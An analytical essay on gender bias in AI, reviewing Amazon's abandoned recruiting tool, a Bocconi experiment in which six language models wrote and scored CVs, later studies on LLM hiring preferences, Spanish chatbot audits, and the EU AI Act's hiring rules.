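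Hupont Torres says that discrimination lies in the use of an algorithm rather than in the algorithm itself. That is too strong, because Microsoft's service misclassified a fifth of the darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* before any police officer or employer had used it on them. But a biased algorithm and a discriminatory use of one call for different responses. Castro Valle and Montes Jaramillo (2026), in *Reconocimiento facial retrospectivo (RFR) y perfilamiento racial*, trace racial profiling to both technical and legal shortcomings in the use of face recognition for public security. Testing the software could reveal a gap in error rates, but not whether the police should be running the searches at all.

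Leslie acknowledges that supporters point to searches for missing children, safer borders and convenient phone unlocking. These benefits depend on more than one use of the technology, so a country could ban police from searching for faces in a crowd and still let people unlock their phones. A phone only needs to compare its owner's face with one stored record.

In *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net demands a ban on face recognition rather than better design or regulation. It republished its case in November 2026 after the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that the authorities would use face recognition to identify protesters. Software that identified every protester correctly, whatever their gender or skin colour, would pass the test in Fernández's article but make the group's objection more urgent.

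## Hiring algorithms, chatbots and the remedies she proposes

Fernández fears a society in which only the privileged deal with people, and hiring software can come close to it. The software compares an applicant with a pattern learned from earlier applicants, and someone it rejects may never find out that no person read the application. Her explanation of bias also implies that if a company has mostly hired men, a program that learns from its records will favour men.

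### Amazon's recruiting tool

Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported a case of this in October 2018. Since 2014 a team in Amazon's Edinburgh office had been building software that gave job applicants one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. The team trained it on CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts favoured men. The program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women-only colleges.

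Amazon's engineers made the program ignore those terms, but could not rule out that it would find others. It had learned to recognise about 50,000 terms. It gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as writing code, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on men's CVs. If "executed" appeared on 40% of men's CVs and 20% of women's, and the program added ten points for it, men would gain four points on average and women two, even though the program had no record of anyone's gender. To remove the whole effect, the engineers would have had to delete every word that women and men use at different rates, including many that describe the work.

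Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because, according to Dastin's sources, the program also recommended unqualified people almost at random. The sources said recruiters had looked at the program's ratings but hadn't relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. The case therefore illustrates well how a program acquires a bias, but it is weak evidence that anyone missed out on a job as a result. It fits Fernández's emphasis on data, though treating ten years of applications as a guide to the ideal employee was Amazon's design choice.

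### An experiment with 35,280 CVs

A chatbot can learn similar patterns without a company's records, because its training text already describes who does which job. Some job seekers now use chatbots to write their CVs, and some employers use them to screen applicants' CVs. A team at Bocconi University in Milan tested both steps in *Automating Inequality?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) on 16 November 2026. Elass (2024) had publicly registered the plan more than two years earlier, in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Registering a plan in advance makes it harder for researchers to pick out striking results afterwards. The plan was to tell a model that the job seeker was a woman or a man, or not to mention gender, and then to compare the CVs and how many passed the screening.

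The team used six language models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. It chose 98 occupations from the US labour market, according to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* ("Top neural networks caught being sexist and underpaying women in IT"). There were 35,280 CVs, or 60 for each model in each occupation. The researchers changed only the job seeker's gender in the request, then had the models score the candidates and suggest a salary.

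The models wrote women's CVs differently from men's from the start, putting more stress on friendliness, helpfulness and willingness to take on extra duties, qualities that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then deleted names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, and trained a separate program to guess from the remaining words whether each CV was for a woman or a man. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Removing the direct signs had therefore left other clues to gender, a difficulty Amazon's engineers had also faced.

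The models scored women about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. Part of the gap came from the wording of the CVs and part from the gender label, since the models could score an identical document differently when the researchers changed "woman" to "man".

Even a gap of 2.7% can lead to rejections when an employer sets a pass mark. If the mark is 80, a CV that would score 82 for a man scores 79.8 for a woman and fails. When the team simulated a first screening, women's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's in the occupations with the fewest women.

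Across all 98 occupations the average gap in scores was close to zero. An invented example with two occupations shows how that can happen. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each job:

| Occupation | Men who pass | Women who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Childcare worker | 45 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Both together | 95 of 200 | 95 of 200 |

An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would approve the software, although it treats women and men differently in both jobs. The totals also match with more realistic numbers of applicants. If 900 men and 100 women apply to be electricians, and 100 men and 900 women apply for childcare jobs, 495 of the 1,000 men and 495 of the 1,000 women pass. The software still steers people towards the work their own gender already does. If electricians earn more than childcare workers, women lose money even though the overall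 pass rates are equal.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, drew the same lesson in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). He described the models as a mirror of the labour market and called for auditing each occupation separately. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), economists in Mexico who tested CV screening with synthetic data, also concluded that fairness checks must be context-specific.

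The pattern supports Fernández's claim that AI copies its data. A general preference for men would have lowered women's scores everywhere, but these scores follow the existing division of labour. The support is indirect because the researchers did not retrain the models on different text to see whether the pattern changed. The scores also don't support the broader claim that AI disadvantages women in hiring, since men were disadvantaged in jobs that few men hold.

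The salary suggestions were less symmetrical. When the researchers stated the candidate's gender, the models suggested on average 1.6% less for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with an especially wide pay gap, the difference reached about $186. When a name indicated gender instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 suggested more. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes a separate Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses, in which the same candidate received different salary advice depending on gender. A woman who treats such advice as objective may ask for too little, and her lower salary may then enter the records used to train later systems.

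The Bocconi team also tried some remedies. Giving the models detailed information about education and experience made the CVs more alike, but the bias in scoring remained. Asking for gender neutrality had little effect. Asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation, which is several times the gap the instruction was meant to close. Carrasco Farré finds this important because, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions.

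All these experiments were in English and concerned US jobs. They did not follow real applicants, so they cannot measure how many women or men have missed out on a job this way.

### Models that prefer women

Carrasco Farré thinks the cancelling effect explains why earlier studies disagreed. It may explain the studies that reported an average near zero, but it does not explain Rozado's results in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025). Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. The models consistently favoured the woman across the occupations he tested. Choosing between two people is a different task from scoring one, and the Bocconi models were reading CVs that models had written, but it is not obvious why either difference should reverse the result.

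*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran a similar test on thirteen models. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the well-known ones, favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. It accepted the man and rejected the woman in 1,750 pairs of otherwise matching applications, and did the reverse in 827. These figures imply about 48,000 pairs, so gender made no difference to its answer in roughly 95% of them. Ten newer models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.8 points, and two showed no gap.

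This preference for women would be hard to explain if AI simply copied the labour market. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found a slight preference for women. They suspect that it comes from post-training, when the company adjusts a model that has already learned from text, partly to correct its biases. If they are right, the company's correction has outweighed the stereotype in the data, and the remaining bias results from a design choice.

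VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that leading models favoured female candidates and disadvantaged Black men in particular. Comparing only the average results for women and men would miss this intersectional bias.

Sometimes a candidate's position on the page affects an AI's choice more than gender does. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man with a woman in *Fragile preferences*, it chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but it chose whoever was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. An employer could largely cancel the position preference by running every comparison in both orders.

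Models can also form biases that were not in their training data. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a hiring game in which researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago had language models assign members of four invented ethnic groups to jobs. After each choice, the model learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every candidate was equally likely to succeed, but the models still developed stereotypes about the groups, and did so more readily than people had. This could happen because, if the first doctor from the Tufa group fails by bad luck and the model hires no more Tufa doctors, it never receives the evidence that would correct it. A perfectly balanced training set would not prevent this, but a rule requiring the model to keep trying candidates from every group might.

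### Chatbots in Spanish

Chatbots also write about people in settings other than hiring. The LOVELACE project examined them in education and health, and Spain's Instituto de las Mujeres (Institute for Women), a government body, published the results. In *Desarrollo de métodos de evaluación del sesgo de género en los chatbots*, Carrillo Murcia, Vicente Ripoll and colleagues set out to find gender bias in the texts chatbots produce and to give users tools for measuring and preventing it.

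The team had ChatGPT write practical cases of the kind students discuss in class, then analysed the characters' jobs, workplaces, profiles, behaviour and feelings for gender roles and stereotypes. Counting women and men would not have been enough, because a set of cases could contain equal numbers of each and still make every manager decisive and every female employee anxious.

Carrillo Murcia and colleagues also studied whether better instructions reduce the bias, examined chatbots for health training, and built their own version of ChatGPT to promote inclusive language in education. Inclusive language is a narrower goal than fair treatment, because a chatbot could write *la persona candidata* ("the candidate") throughout and still recommend a lower salary for a woman.

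One part of the project used ChatGPT-4o to detect gender bias in texts. Software can read far more cases than a person can, but a detector with the same biases as the writer may not flag a hospital where all the nurses are women. The researchers therefore had good reason to plan a blind evaluation comparing human and AI performance.

### What she and Gendered Innovations recommend

Fernández wants to correct society as well as the algorithms, and much of her own work, including Inspira STEAM and her board game, addresses society. For the software, her examples suggest using training data that include the people now left out, and mixed teams that will think of tests an all-male team might miss. Her insistence that technology is not neutral is also a practical remedy, because people who believe a machine is objective have little reason to check it.

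Fernández belongs to the European expert group of Gendered Innovations, a project directed by the Stanford historian of science Londa Schiebinger. Schiebinger distinguishes between fixing the numbers by recruiting more women, fixing the institutions by changing how careers work, and fixing the knowledge by making sex and gender part of the research itself. The European Commission published the expert group's work in 2020 as *Gendered Innovations 2*, which concentrates on fixing the knowledge. It asks researchers to consider from the start whether sex, gender and other traits affect the problem they are studying, and it asks funders and journals to check that researchers have done so.

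In a 2018 article in Nature, Schiebinger and the computer scientist James Zou applied this approach to AI. They recommended that people who compile training data record where the data come from and whom they describe. They also said developers should measure how well a system works for different groups, as *Gender Shades* did for facial analysis, and could use a second program to test the first for bias. The PNAS results suggest that developers would also need to separate the occupations, because testing a hiring tool on women as a single group would have found almost nothing.

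None of these measures depends on who carries them out, so it is important to know whether having more women in technical teams, as Fernández calls for, would itself reduce bias.

### Women programmers or better data

People who build software disagree about whether women's participation makes AI less biased. In El Cronista, Pamela Scheurer, a systems engineer who co-founded the data company Nubimetrics, says it makes no difference whether men, women or transgender people program an algorithm, because AI will reproduce whatever discrimination exists. María Paula Prado Ramírez, a software architect, says models become more inclusive when women take part in the studies that precede them. Rodríguez Fernández (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, género y trabajo*, argues that gaps in the data on women combine with a mostly male workforce and masculine assumptions in the programming.

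Bo Cowgill and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020). They had about 400 AI engineers each write a program to predict people's mathematical ability. They randomly varied the quality of the engineers' training data, as well as their incentives, technical advice and reminders about bias. They then checked 8.2 million predictions against the actual mathematical performance of about 20,000 people.

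Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers who received it worked harder and responded more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, or by engineers who showed less bias on a psychological test of how strongly people associate men with careers.

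This is a serious problem for Fernández's argument if it depends on women writing fairer code. A second result partly supports the case for mixed teams, however. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar mistakes, so combining programs from different groups improved the predictions. Suppose two men's programs both overestimate a candidate's score by 10 points. Their average is also 10 points too high. If a woman's program underestimates the same score by 8 points, averaging it with one of the men's leaves an error of only 1 point, even though her program alone is only 2 points more accurate than his. A company gets this benefit only if it combines the engineers' work, so hiring one woman and giving her a separate task would not produce it.

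The experiment also gave every engineer the same problem to solve. In a company, somebody first decides whether to build the system, whose data to collect and what to test. Fernández's story of the crash-test dummy concerns those decisions. Seo and Chung point out in *When AI Met Gender* that men largely decide which tasks to automate and how, because women make up only a small part of the AI workforce. Ernesto Mislej, an Argentine data scientist whom El Cronista also interviewed, gives the example of a company that lets software optimise its advertisements for a chief technology officer. The advertisements will go mostly to men because most chief technology officers are men. He thinks designers have a duty to ask whether a model should be directing the advertisements at all. Cowgill and colleagues did not test whether women ask that question more often than men.

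Good jobs and an equal say in a powerful industry are among the reasons to want more women in engineering, apart from any effect on bias. But the experiment suggests that money for making a particular hiring tool fairer is better spent on the data first.

### Spain's supervisor and the EU rules

Fernández can now contribute to public policy through the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA). Deusto (2026) announced on 15 July that she belongs to the "Women and AI" group in the agency's Ideas Lab, a forum for experts in fields such as technology, law, education and philosophy. AESIA set up the group with the Institute for Women, the publisher of LOVELACE, to tackle gender-based violence that technology makes easier and to help eliminate gender bias in AI systems. The group's recommendations will inform policy proposals.

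The European Union's AI Act, the main law in this area, classes recruitment software as high-risk. The category includes programs that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers both Amazon's tool and Mislej's example. Makers of such systems must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The Act requires the overseer to be aware of automation bias, which is close to Fernández's warning. Employers that use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about candidates must tell those candidates.

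Those duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, so an employer could go on using an old program for years. Since 2 February 2025, however, employers have been banned from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

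EU equality law forbids sex discrimination in recruitment whether a person or a program makes the choice, but discrimination is harder to prove when a rejected candidate cannot see the scores. The AI Act's documentation should help, provided that someone checks the results for each occupation as well as the average. The Act's data rules require a search for bias but not separate results for each occupation, so a maker who tested only the overall gap between women and men could report the reassuring bottom row of the electrician and childcare table.
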